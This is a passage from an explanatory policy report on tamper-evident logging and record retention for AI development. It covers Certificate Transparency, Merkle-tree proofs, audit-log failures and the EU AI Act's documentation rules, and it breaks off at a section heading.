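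Opposition politicians want the regulator, the NRA, to repeat some calculations itself. Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member of parliament, asked it to do so on 24 November, and it declined, according to *Regulator Should Run Its Own Analysis* (2026) in the party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata.

We can use the invented scores to estimate what a repeat could find. If the NRA generated its own 20 waves for each scenario, two honest averages would differ by about 3 points by chance. If Chubu had built a set around 85, the 15-point gap would be nearly five times that, and one repeat would probably expose it. A picked set at 94 would look like chance in any one scenario, and only a run of low results across dozens of scenarios would reveal it. The repeats would take staff and computing time, but much less than the investigation has since taken.

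### How false records come to light

Routine inspection exposed none of these cases:

| Case | Period affected | What started the investigation | Where the true information was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Creusot | Files back to 1965 | Physical test of a part | The forge's own archive |
| Korean parts | Deliveries from 2003 to 2012 | KHNP's report to the ministry | The organisations named on the certificates |
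| Korean cables | Found in 2013 | Tip-off | The original test results |
| Hamaoka | About 2012 until the inquiry | Tip-off | The contractor's reports |

A physical test is the hardest evidence to dispute, because the steel's properties don't depend on anyone's honesty. But a test covers only one part, and a bad result doesn't show whether someone lied. The test at Le Creusot mattered mainly because ASN refused to treat the result as an isolated fault.

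The archive search that followed worked because the forge had kept records of the true results. A search of Chubu's documents was much less successful because staff had never written down their reasons and the contractor's reports left out the rejected waves. A search can also miss problems if it doesn't go back far enough. Areva's first search only went back to 2010, so it didn't cover the Fessenheim shell, which the forge had made in 2008.

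Checking with the issuer is the cheapest method and can be routine. If a buyer gets each certificate straight from the laboratory, a supplier can't alter it on the way. The check fails if the laboratory is corrupt, or if the certificate is genuine but the work behind it was selective. Chubu's contractor apparently reported its work accurately enough to expose the company, but the NRA had to ask for the reports. A regulator of AI developers could likewise require outside testers to send it their transcripts directly.

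Tip-offs exposed the cases that documents alone would probably not have revealed. They depend on someone who knows about the problem, is willing to report it and can take it to someone other than their own managers. At Hamaoka, staff had been raising the problem internally for more than six years before the report to the NRA. Even after that report, the company kept offering explanations until the NRA asked for documents that another firm had written.

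## Certificate Transparency and tamper-evident logs

Japan's nuclear regulator found that Chubu Electric had overwritten data after the inquiry into its earthquake calculations began. An organisation that holds the only copy of a log can often alter it without leaving a trace. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the web, lets outsiders detect deleted or altered entries. Its designers built it after a break-in at a Dutch company in 2011.

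### The break-in at DigiNotar

A browser checks that it has reached the real google.com by looking at the site's certificate, a file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site's encryption key. In 2011 browsers trusted many authorities, and any of them could issue a certificate for almost any website. Each authority kept its own records of the certificates it issued, so Google had no reliable way to find out that a stranger held a certificate in its name.

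DigiNotar was one of these authorities. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report by the security firm Fox-IT, dates the break-in to 17 June 2011 and the first false certificate to 10 July. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem. But it had missed one for google.com, which someone posted publicly on 28 August. By then attackers had used it for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran.

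Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but couldn't say whether there were more. DigiNotar generally kept its log files on the same servers that the intruder had taken over and had tampered with the logs. Investigators could therefore use suspicious entries as clues, but couldn't conclude anything from their absence. They also found serial numbers that matched no certificate in DigiNotar's official records. Since nobody could separate all the false certificates from the genuine ones, the affected authorities had to revoke everything they had issued. DigiNotar went bankrupt. *Operation Black Tulip*, from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticised the company for not reporting the attack immediately.

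### Public logs of certificates

The hack motivated Certificate Transparency (CT), according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Under CT, authorities submit new certificates to public logs run by several independent organisations, including Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Each log returns a signed receipt. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with receipts from at least two logs, so an attacker can't do much with an unlogged certificate. Google can search the logs for certificates it never requested.

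The logs don't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, but they shorten the time it can stay hidden. A log may delay adding a certificate after issuing the receipt, and an attacker can use a false certificate for up to twice the maximum delay before outsiders can see it, which is two days if the limit is 24 hours.

The first specification, RFC 6962, dates from 2013. The Internet Engineering Task Force published the official replacement, *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), in December 2021 with the status "experimental". In practice, log operators have been moving to a different design, the static CT API. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit certificate authority, expects this design to have "substantially lower resource requirements" (*Reflections on a Year of Sunlight*, 2025). Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, announced that Let's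 Encrypt would shut its older logs on 28 February 2026, and Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now lists only logs of the new type as operating. In November 2025, DeBlasio wrote in *Discussion* that the team behind Chrome's CT rules was increasingly comfortable dropping its requirement that one log be of the older type. All three designs use the same underlying cryptography.

### From a hash to a tree

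SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash, and changing one letter of a file changes about half the bits of its hash. Finding two different files with the same hash by trial and error would take about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

Separate hashes protect individual files but not a collection, because someone can delete a file along with its hash. A hash chain links entries by calculating each entry's hash from its contents and the previous entry's hash. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking timestamps this way in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). If someone edits entry 100 in a chain of 4,500, its hash and every later hash change.

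But a forger with access to the whole log can recalculate those 4,401 hashes in a fraction of a second, and the new chain will be consistent. Cutting off the last hundred entries is even easier, because the remaining chain is still valid. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose hash chains for AI development records and write that auditors can replay a chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated it. This check works only if the auditor already has a recent hash from somewhere else, or if signatures protect the chain from a forger who doesn't hold the key. Their design allows for both, but the simple version in their software uses neither.

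Chains are also slow to check. To show that the first entry belongs to a chain of 4,500, the log's operator has to produce hashes for all the later entries. A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle described in the 1980s, makes this much quicker. With eight transcripts, it works like this:

1. Hash each transcript, giving eight hashes.
2. Join the hashes in pairs (1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on) and hash each pair, giving four.
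3. Join and hash those in pairs, giving two.
4. Join and hash the last two, giving one hash, called the root, that depends on every transcript.

Suppose a reviewer has the root and transcript 3 and wants to know whether the transcript was in the tree. The developer supplies an inclusion proof made up of three hashes: the one for transcript 4, the one for the pair 1 and 2, and the one for transcripts 5 to 8. The reviewer hashes transcript 3, combines the result with each of these in turn, and compares the final hash with the root. If they match, the transcript was in the tree. The proof doesn't reveal the contents of the other seven transcripts. *RFC 9162* also puts different bytes in front of entries and pairs before hashing them, so nobody can pass off a hash from the middle of the tree as an entry.

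Doubling the number of transcripts adds one hash to the proof. The invented developer in the first section ran 4,500 attempts, which is between 2^12 (4,096) and 2^13 (8,192), so its tree is 13 levels deep and a proof needs at most 13 hashes of 32 bytes, or 416 bytes. Some proofs are shorter because the tree isn't full, and the last four transcripts need only six hashes each. For 80 million entries the limit is 27 hashes, or 864 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) gives 3 KB for a log of that size in a 2009 design by Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach, which is still small.

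### Signed tree heads and growing logs

The log's operator regularly issues a signed tree head, which contains the root, the number of entries and the time. The operator can't credibly deny a tree head it has signed. If the invented developer had logged all 4,500 transcripts and then given the reviewer only 1,500, the tree head would have shown that 3,000 were missing.

Reviewers also need to know that nobody rewrote old entries while adding new ones. Suppose the developer had logged 3,000 transcripts by Tuesday and all 4,500 by Friday, and the reviewer kept Tuesday's tree head. The consistency proof has 11 hashes, or 352 bytes. Seven of them cover blocks of the first 3,000 transcripts (2,048, 512, 256, 128, 32, 16 and 8), and the reviewer combines them to rebuild Tuesday's root. The other four cover the remaining transcripts, and the reviewer combines all 11 to rebuild Friday's root. If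 someone had replaced one of Tuesday's transcripts, no set of hashes would produce both roots.

### Witnesses and readers

An operator can still cheat by keeping two logs. It could show an auditor a tree with 4,500 transcripts and a regulator one with 1,500, each with valid signatures and proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, known as a split view, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Users could catch the operator by comparing the tree heads they have received, but *RFC 9162* doesn't define how to do this.

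A later idea is to have independent organisations, called witnesses, sign each tree head. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a proposed system for sealing records of what AI agents did, adopts a version devised by Ewa Syta and colleagues. In a simple scheme, each witness needs to store only the last tree head it signed for each log. When the operator presents a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs only if the new log extends the old one. The witness never has to see the entries.

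With three witnesses, a reviewer might accept any tree head that two of them have signed. Two conflicting tree heads would need four signatures from three witnesses, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness won't do. Requiring all three signatures is safer, since every witness would then have to cheat, but no new tree head can be accepted while any witness is offline.

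Public logs expose errors only if someone reads the entries. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates for Cloudflare's address 1.1.1.1 without permission. Fina said they were internal tests. The certificates were in the public logs the whole time, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, from outsiders, even though it sells alerts meant to catch such certificates. Its alerts didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses, and it had not turned on alerts for all its own sites because there were too many to review. The logs worked as designed, but the error still lasted 18 months. A regulator that collects AI developers' fingerprints and never compares them with anything would miss errors in the same way.

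### Timestamps and build records

A trusted timestamp is simpler than a log. Under RFC 3161, a 2001 standard, the owner of a file sends its hash to a timestamp authority, which adds the time, signs both and returns them. The authority never sees the file. Anyone can later confirm that the file existed at the time of the timestamp. KPMG staff forged meeting minutes for inspectors. They could not have obtained timestamps with the earlier dates, so a rule requiring timestamps would have exposed the forgery.

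A timestamp shows only that a file existed by a certain date, not whether other files exist. A developer could timestamp two test plans, one with a limit of 20% and another with 35%, then reveal whichever suits the result. If both plans had to go into a single log under the label "test plan", a reviewer would see two entries and ask for both.

Software companies use signed build records to show how they made a program. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) extends this practice to AI models. The developer records the training data, code, settings, processor type, and start and end times, then signs the record and ties it to the hash of the model file. *Atlas* (2025) also puts such records in a Merkle log so that outsiders can check them.

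Build records matter because even a small change to a model file changes its hash completely. Developers often convert a model to a more compact number format before release, so the released file's hash won't match the tested file's, even if the model behaves almost identically. A signed record of the conversion, with the old hash as input and the new one as output, connects the two files. The reviewer still has to decide whether the conversion could have changed the test results.

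### Lodging fingerprints of AI development records

Laurie and colleagues note that the CT mechanism could log any kind of data. An AI developer could keep its records in-house and send only their hashes to a regulator, an auditor or an independent log:

| Record | When to lodge its hash | What a reviewer can check later |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | When the developer saves the snapshot | Staff tested this file and not another |
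| Test plan and settings | Before the first run | Staff did not change the plan after seeing results |
| Transcript | When the attempt ends | Nobody has edited or replaced the file |
| Decision paper | When the decision-maker signs | The paper existed before release, with the same reasons |

If the developer keeps its transcripts in unrewritable storage, the hashes let an outsider verify them without trusting whoever runs the storage.

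Ojewale and colleagues would let companies share a signed reference to a log entry along with a few harmless details, such as a model's version number. Their scheme would also log human decisions, including approvals and waivers, with the name of the responsible person and the reason. A stricter profile of the scheme would require an approval to appear in the log before any deployment, so a program could flag a release that nobody had approved.

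A lodged hash can still reveal a file's contents if they are easy to guess. Suppose a file contains only a score, from 0.0% to 100.0%. An outsider can hash all 1,001 possibilities and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it, but it must then keep that number for as long as it keeps the file.

### What the proposals cost

Hashing takes little computing time. The reference software for *AuditWeave* (2026), an evidence log for AI-assisted work, recorded about 44,600 events per second on one processor core. Recording took 93 times as long as it did without protection, but the extra time is negligible next to a single model call, which typically takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds. If each of the 4,500 transcripts had 200 events, logging all 900,000 would take about 20 seconds. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity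 Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026), which deals with small connected devices, reports more than 130,000 log entries per second and less than 5 MB of memory for 100,000 records.

Large systems can be slower. Seyedkazemi Ardebili uploaded sealed records from 314 machines and found that the service lost none but handled at most 61.6 requests per second, even as the load increased. The slowest 1% of uploads took 26.8 seconds or more. At one request per transcript, 4,500 transcripts would still take only 73 seconds. The developers of these systems ran the tests themselves and did not include the staff time needed to connect a log to a company's existing tools, which is probably the larger burden.

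### Accurate logs of false records

In NovaFabric, anyone who holds the signing key can seal a false record, and no later check will detect it. The system rejected the three kinds of tampering in its tests, but all three involved changing records after they were sealed.

One remedy is to have someone other than the developer create the record. *AIBoMGen* (2026) has the training platform record the inputs, settings and outputs, although it covers only training. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) runs the model in a protected area of a processor, which signs evidence of which model, prompt and scoring rules it loaded. In Notarized Agents, a design Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes, the outside services that an AI agent calls sign receipts for those calls, much as a stock exchange keeps its own copy of a trader's orders.

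Another remedy is to repeat part of the training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could occasionally save a hash of the model weights in their memory during training, ideally signed by the chip. Verifiers could then re-run a segment of the training in a data centre that both sides trust and check whether it reaches the recorded result.

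An accurately recorded hash of a model's weights identifies the model the developer tested, but a reviewer still has to judge the tests. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that the hash provides no direct assurance about how the model behaves, and that no generally effective method exists for finding backdoors planted during training.

### Events that never reach the log

In February 2026 OpenAI discovered that it had been losing audit-log events for some of its business customers. These logs record administrative changes, such as creating an access key or removing a user. OpenAI (2026) traced the loss to November 2025, when it split a large service into smaller ones. One of the new services lacked a setting it needed to publish the events, so it kept running but dropped them.

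OpenAI's alerts missed this because an unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring, and no alert checked for a fall in the number of events. Engineers opened an incident on 19 February after customers reported the problem, and deployed a fix in a little over two hours. The loss affected 18 types of event. OpenAI could reconstruct some events from other data, but not who had made each change. For six types, it could recover only the latest update to each item. A customer investigating a stolen access key from that period might learn that someone created the key but not who created it.

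Nothing suggests that anyone did this on purpose, and these were customers' logs, not records of OpenAI's safety tests. But a Merkle tree would not have helped, because every entry that reached the log would have had a valid proof and every new tree head would have been consistent with the last.

If every service has to send an hourly count of its events, even when the count is zero, a missing count can reveal this kind of failure within an hour. OpenAI has since added monitoring for unexpected drops in each type of event and is adding a second copy of the details about who made each change.

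Some logging systems drop events by design. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric must never delay the AI agent it records, so it may discard or summarise events when the collection service is down or local storage is full. In his tests it recorded every expected call to a model and every call through the main tool interface, but only about 65% of the kinds of evidence that the test scenarios should have produced. Never delaying the agent makes sense for a system serving customers, but safety tests can usually wait, so a developer could refuse to start a run until an outside log has confirmed that it saved the entry. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) studies that confirmation step for records of AI policy decisions, and has the software report how durably it has stored the record for each request.

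Deliberate omission is harder to prevent for AI tests than for certificates. Browsers reject an unlogged certificate, so an attacker gains little by keeping one out of the logs, whereas a developer benefits from leaving out an unwelcome test result. Keeping the run register in the log removes most of this advantage, since staff enter each run before they know its result. Staff could still run tests without entering them, and a reviewer would need outside evidence, such as computing bills, to notice.

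## The EU AI Act's documentation and logging rules for high-risk systems

AI developers can choose whether to adopt tamper-evident logs, but the EU will soon require some logging. The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, requires automatic logs, a technical file and a quality management system for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. A few fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work.

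### Which systems count, and from when

Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that an independent body must already check under EU law, as with many medical devices. Others are high-risk because of their use. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. The classification depends on what a system is for, not on how capable its model is.

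A provider can claim an exception for an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its assessment that the system qualifies before selling it, and show that assessment to national authorities on request, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Systems that profile people never qualify, and a tool that ranks job applicants by analysing their CVs almost certainly profiles them.

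The duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and those for products by a year to 2 August 2028. Its preamble explains that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

Systems already on the market on those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without the Act requiring any of the records below, as long as the provider did not significantly change the tool's design.

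### The technical file

Article 11 requires the provider to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, which include the system's version and its relation to earlier ones, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the training data, and the changes made during the system's life.

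The entry on testing is the most useful to a reviewer. The file must describe the test procedures, data and metrics, and contain "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". Article 9 also requires the provider to test against metrics and thresholds it defined in advance. A reviewer should therefore be able to find the pass mark, who signed the result and when.

Annex IV is still worded more loosely than the US rule that requires pharmaceutical laboratories to keep complete data from every test. It does not define a test log, so one provider might file every output and another only a table of scores. It also doesn't require a register of test runs, so a reviewer may not notice that a test is missing.

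The provider has to keep revising the technical file, so unlike an audit file, it has no closing date. Neither Article 11 nor Article 18, which sets the retention period, expressly requires the provider to keep old versions. A reviewer in 2031 may therefore not know what the file contained when the system went on sale, apart from the dated reports.

Article 17 also requires providers to have a quality management system, with written procedures for testing, data handling and record-keeping, and a document setting out who is responsible for each. For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the provider assesses its own compliance, so outsiders might not read its documentation until something goes wrong.

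### What the logs must capture

High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their life, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The logs have to serve these purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may become a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system after sale
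- helping the deployer monitor it in operation

The logging duty is mainly about design. The articles on logs don't expressly require anyone to leave logging switched on, although deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which can require it. The EU's draft rules for medicine manufacturers are stricter on this point, since ordinary users can't turn off the audit trail.

The Act sets minimum contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a police watch list:

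| Minimum entry | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| Start and end of each use | Whether staff used the system only when they had permission |
| Reference database searched | Whether they used the right watch list |
| Input data that led to a match | Whether the image resembles the person identified |
| People who verified the result | Whether the required people checked it |

At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

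If a camera scans 10,000 faces and reports 12 matches, the log must include those 12 images so a reviewer can find false alarms. It can omit the other 9,988, so the reviewer can't count the wanted people the system missed. Lawmakers had good reason for this limit, because keeping the other images would mean storing the faces of thousands of passers-by.

### How long the records last

The Act sets very different periods for documents and logs:

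| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file, quality management documents, certifiers' decisions, declaration of conformity | Provider | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| Automatic logs | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | A period suited to the system's purpose, and at least 6 months |

The ten-year period starts when the system is first sold. The provider of a tool that went on sale in 2028 could therefore discard the file by 2039, even if the tool was still ranking applicants, unless a later redesign had restarted the period. US securities firms, by contrast, keep a compliance manual for three years after they stop using it. Each member state must also decide how the documents will remain available if a provider goes bankrupt.

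Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. Authorities can obtain the logs and the technical file from a provider by making a reasoned request.

### A rejected applicant, three years on

In a hypothetical case, a provider puts a ranking tool on the market on 10 January 2028. An employer uses it in March to shortlist 40 of 400 applicants. A woman who was not shortlisted complains of sex discrimination on 3 April, and a reviewer takes up the case in April 2031.

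National bodies that enforce equality law can now get the records through the authority that supervises AI systems, which must ask the provider or employer for them where necessary. If everyone kept only the legal minimum, the reviewer would find this:

| Question | Relevant record | Position in April 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| What did the designers mean the tool to reward? | Technical file | Available until at least January 2038 |
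| Did the provider test it for bias against women? | Signed test reports | Available until at least January 2038 |
| Which version ranked her? | Log of that day | Possibly gone since September 2028 |
| What scores did she and the others get? | Log, if the provider designed it to store scores | Possibly gone since September 2028 |
| Did a recruiter read her application? | None that the Act clearly requires | Unknown unless the employer kept notes |

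The reviewer can't rerun the tool to fill the gaps. Article 18 requires the provider to keep documents about the tool for ten years, but not the software itself. The employer has also probably deleted the CVs.

The lost scores matter because discrimination often shows up only across a group. Suppose half of the 400 applicants were women, and the shortlist had 30 men and 10 women, or 15% of the men and 5% of the women. If sex made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance only once or twice in a thousand vacancies. It would justify a closer look, though it wouldn't prove discrimination, since the men might have had more relevant experience. A reviewer with the log could calculate the gap in minutes. If the log is gone, the main evidence left is the provider's own test report, which may accurately show equal treatment on a different set of applicants.

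The articles on logs don't require anyone to stop deleting them once someone complains. Other law may, and a careful employer would save the log on 3 April. But an employer that deletes its logs automatically after six months, and doesn't connect the complaint with the tool, could lose them without meaning to hide anything.

### Unfinished standards

Technical standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail. Once the EU officially lists a European standard for the Act, regulators presume that companies following the standard meet the requirements it covers.

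Two logging standards were in progress in mid-2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, provides the technical base, and the European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and connects it to the Act. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June, and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists 14 June 2027 as the publication date of the international standard's European edition. If that date holds, providers of Annex III systems will have less than six months to adapt.

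The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has sections on choosing which events to log, reassessing that choice over time, storing and protecting logs, and privacy. It covers several topics that Article 12 omits, including log protection. It also refers to a separate quality management standard, prepared for Article 17, that was still a final draft in May.

Some national authorities have filled the gap with their own guides. Spain's AI supervisor published a set of non-binding guides based on a trial with twelve high-risk systems from Spanish companies (AESIA, 2025). The set includes guides on logs and on technical documentation.

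### Vague contents and short retention

aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. It suggests that providers start from their risk assessment by listing the situations that could lead to harm, asking developers whether existing logs would reveal them, and weighing the cost of adding new entries. This method is sensible, but the log will be only as good as the risk assessment. A provider that never considered bias against older applicants would have no reason to log data that could reveal it. Two providers of similar hiring tools could also keep logs that a reviewer can't compare.

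The six-month minimum looks short compared with the three years for which US broker-dealers must keep records of individual orders. It also fits some national time limits for discrimination claims better than others. In Germany, a rejected applicant normally has two months to claim compensation for discrimination, while in France the limit for going to court is five years.

The main defence of both choices is proportionality. High-risk systems range from exam graders to parts of medical devices, and a single list of log entries would suit few of them. Six months is also only a minimum, and the period must suit the system's purpose, so a French authority could argue that a hiring tool's logs should be kept for as long as applicants can sue. The argument seems strong, but no authority has been able to test it yet because the duties haven't started.

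The duty to keep logs is in tension with EU data protection law, which forbids organisations to keep personal data for longer than they need it. An employer's archive of 400 people's CVs and scores could leak, or the employer could reuse it for something else. The Act lets data protection law override its six-month minimum for keeping logs, which seems to allow shorter periods as well as longer ones. If police urgently start live facial recognition in public and a court or independent authority then refuses permission, the Act requires them to delete all data and results from that use immediately. This protects the people on camera but removes most of the evidence of what the police did.

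Privacy is a good reason to delete CVs, but a much weaker reason to delete the tool's version number, settings or the time of each run. An employer could also replace names with codes and keep each applicant's sex and score for several years. These records would still be personal data if anyone could reverse the codes, but they would carry less risk than the full archive and would be enough to calculate the gap between men and women.

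### Logs of use and evidence of safety

Longer retention would help the rejected applicant but would do little for someone reviewing how the provider decided the tool was safe to sell. Suppose the provider ran its bias test on five sets of sample applicants and reported only the best result. The logs from the employer's use start in March 2028, and even a complete archive of them would not cover the four discarded tests. The test logs in the technical file might reveal the discarded tests, if the provider included them.

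The Act, including its logging duty, does not apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Providers must still document the testing behind a system they sell, but they need not document a system they test and then abandon.

For frontier developers the gap is wider, because the high-risk rules apply to particular uses of AI, such as hiring or medical devices, and testing whether a model can help design a virus isn't one of them. If someone builds a hiring tool on that model, the tool's provider and the model's supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The agreement would probably cover how the model handles CVs, and the provider would have no reason to ask for transcripts of virology tests. Any duty to document those tests has to come from the Act's separate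 rules for general-purpose models.

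## The EU's documentation rules for general-purpose AI models

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as the language models behind chatbots, separately from the products that companies build on them. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could lead to large-scale harm. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The duties began on 2 August 2025. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes a transition until August 2027 for models already on the market by then. The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, supervises providers of these models.

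### What the Act requires

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, keep the documentation current and give it to the AI Office on request. Free and open-source models are largely exempt unless they have systemic risk. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models and their physical infrastructure, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* summarises.

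Annex XI sets the minimum documentation. Every provider must describe the model's architecture and size, the training method, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the data, and the computing power and energy used in training. Providers of models with systemic risk must add a detailed description of their evaluation strategies and results, including criteria and metrics. They must also describe any adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

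Annex IV, which covers high-risk systems, requires test logs and signed, dated test reports, whereas Annex XI, which covers general-purpose models, requires only a description of the testing. A company that sells a CV-ranking tool therefore has to document its tests more fully than a company whose general-purpose model might help someone design a virus.

The Act requires the EU representative of a provider based outside the EU to keep a copy of this documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. It sets no retention period for providers based in the EU, such as France's Mistral AI.

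### What the Code of Practice adds

Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show compliance with the Act by following the Code, while others must show it by other means. The Code's record-keeping duties have different retention periods:

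| Measure | Record | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Model documentation, including old versions | Until 10 years after the model goes on the market |
| 7.1 to 7.6 | Report on the model's risks, with a changelog | None stated |
| 9.4 | Information gathered about serious incidents | 5 years from the incident or the document, whichever is later |
| 10.1 | Descriptions of evaluations, architecture and safeguards | 10 years after the model goes on the market |
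| 10.1 | Key decisions in managing risk | None stated |

The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, a copy of the official text, contains the measures for all general-purpose models. Unlike the high-risk rules, Measure 1.1 expressly requires providers to keep old versions of their documentation, so a reviewer in 2031 could see what it contained at the model's release. But the ten-year retention period runs from the model's release, not from the date of each version. If a model is released in January 2027 and the provider revises the documentation in December 2036, the provider has to keep the replaced version for only a month.

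Measure 1.2 requires providers to answer the AI Office's requests with information "in its most up-to-date form". An official who wants the documentation as it stood on release day would have to ask for that version.

Under Measure 1.3, signatories must control documentation for quality and integrity and protect it from "unintended alterations". That would cover a corrupted file or a careless overwrite, but it's much less clear that it covers deliberate changes, such as when KPMG staff forged minutes and Chubu Electric overwrote data. The Code encourages providers to follow established technical standards but doesn't require an audit trail, hashes or storage that nobody can rewrite. The safety and security chapter, which covers evaluation records, has no equivalent clause.

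### The Model Report

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* applies only to models with systemic risk. The main document it requires is the Safety and Security Model Report. This report is close to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Measure 7.2 requires the provider to explain why the risks are acceptable, what safety margin it applied, and how it decided to proceed, including whether outsiders influenced the decision. The provider must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. This is probably the best clause in the chapter, because a reviewer can later check whether any of those conditions occurred, and the provider must update the report if one does. Unlike the rules for US auditors, the measure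 doesn't expressly require the provider to name who made the decision or to record disagreement among staff.

Measure 7.3 requires developers to report "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", along with how staff ran and scored each evaluation, how they elicited the model's capabilities, and how scores compare across model versions and settings. The invented developer from the first section, which scored 12% with a plain prompt and 31% with a tuned setup, would have to report both figures. It might still omit the 31% by deciding that the tuned runs were invalid and so not relevant. The report would then look complete, and the AI Office would have no register of runs to check it against.

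Under Measure 7.6, providers must update the report when something materially undermines their justification, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. Each update needs a version number, a date, and a changelog explaining how and why the report changed. According to the European Commission, providers submit these reports through its EU SEND platform. The AI Office therefore holds its own copy of every version it receives, so a provider can't secretly rewrite an old report, although it could still alter the underlying records.

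The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. The interim version must contain the safety justification but need not include the evaluation results or sample transcripts. The model could therefore be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office sees the evidence for that justification.

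### What five transcripts can show

For each relevant evaluation, the provider must include in the report at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, along with any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk. If the AI Office asks, the provider must also supply "a sufficiently large number" of further random samples.

If 5% of the transcripts in an evaluation are faulty, perhaps because a tool crashed and the software scored the attempt as a failure, a random sample of five has a 77% chance (0.95^5) of containing no faulty transcripts. The AI Office would need at least 59 random transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing a faulty one, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95^n is below 0.05.

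| Share of transcripts that are faulty | Chance that five samples contain none | Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 50% | 3% | 5 |

Five samples are enough only if at least about 45% of the transcripts are faulty, but rarer faults can still matter. The invented developer's plain-prompt test had 1,500 attempts, so a 5% fault rate would affect 75 of them. If all 75 were successes that the software wrongly scored as failures, the true result would be 17% instead of 12%, much closer to the developer's 20% limit.

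The sample is also weak evidence of what the model can do, because with a 12% success rate, five random attempts would all fail 53% of the time.

These calculations assume that the sample is random, but the provider draws it, and the Code doesn't require the provider to record how. A provider could draw several sets and submit the one it liked best, as Chubu Electric's staff did with their simulated earthquakes. If 30% of transcripts were faulty, a single random set of five would have only a 17% chance of being clean, but a provider that drew ten sets would have an 84% chance of finding at least one clean set. The AI Office could prevent this by asking for a numbered list of all the transcripts and choosing the numbers itself.

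The Code presents the five samples as an aid to interpreting the results, and they are useful for that. A reader who sees five full attempts at a hacking task learns what the task involved, how much help the model had and roughly how the grader worked. Checking the score requires a larger sample, which the AI Office can request but can get only if the transcripts still exist.

### Keeping a description

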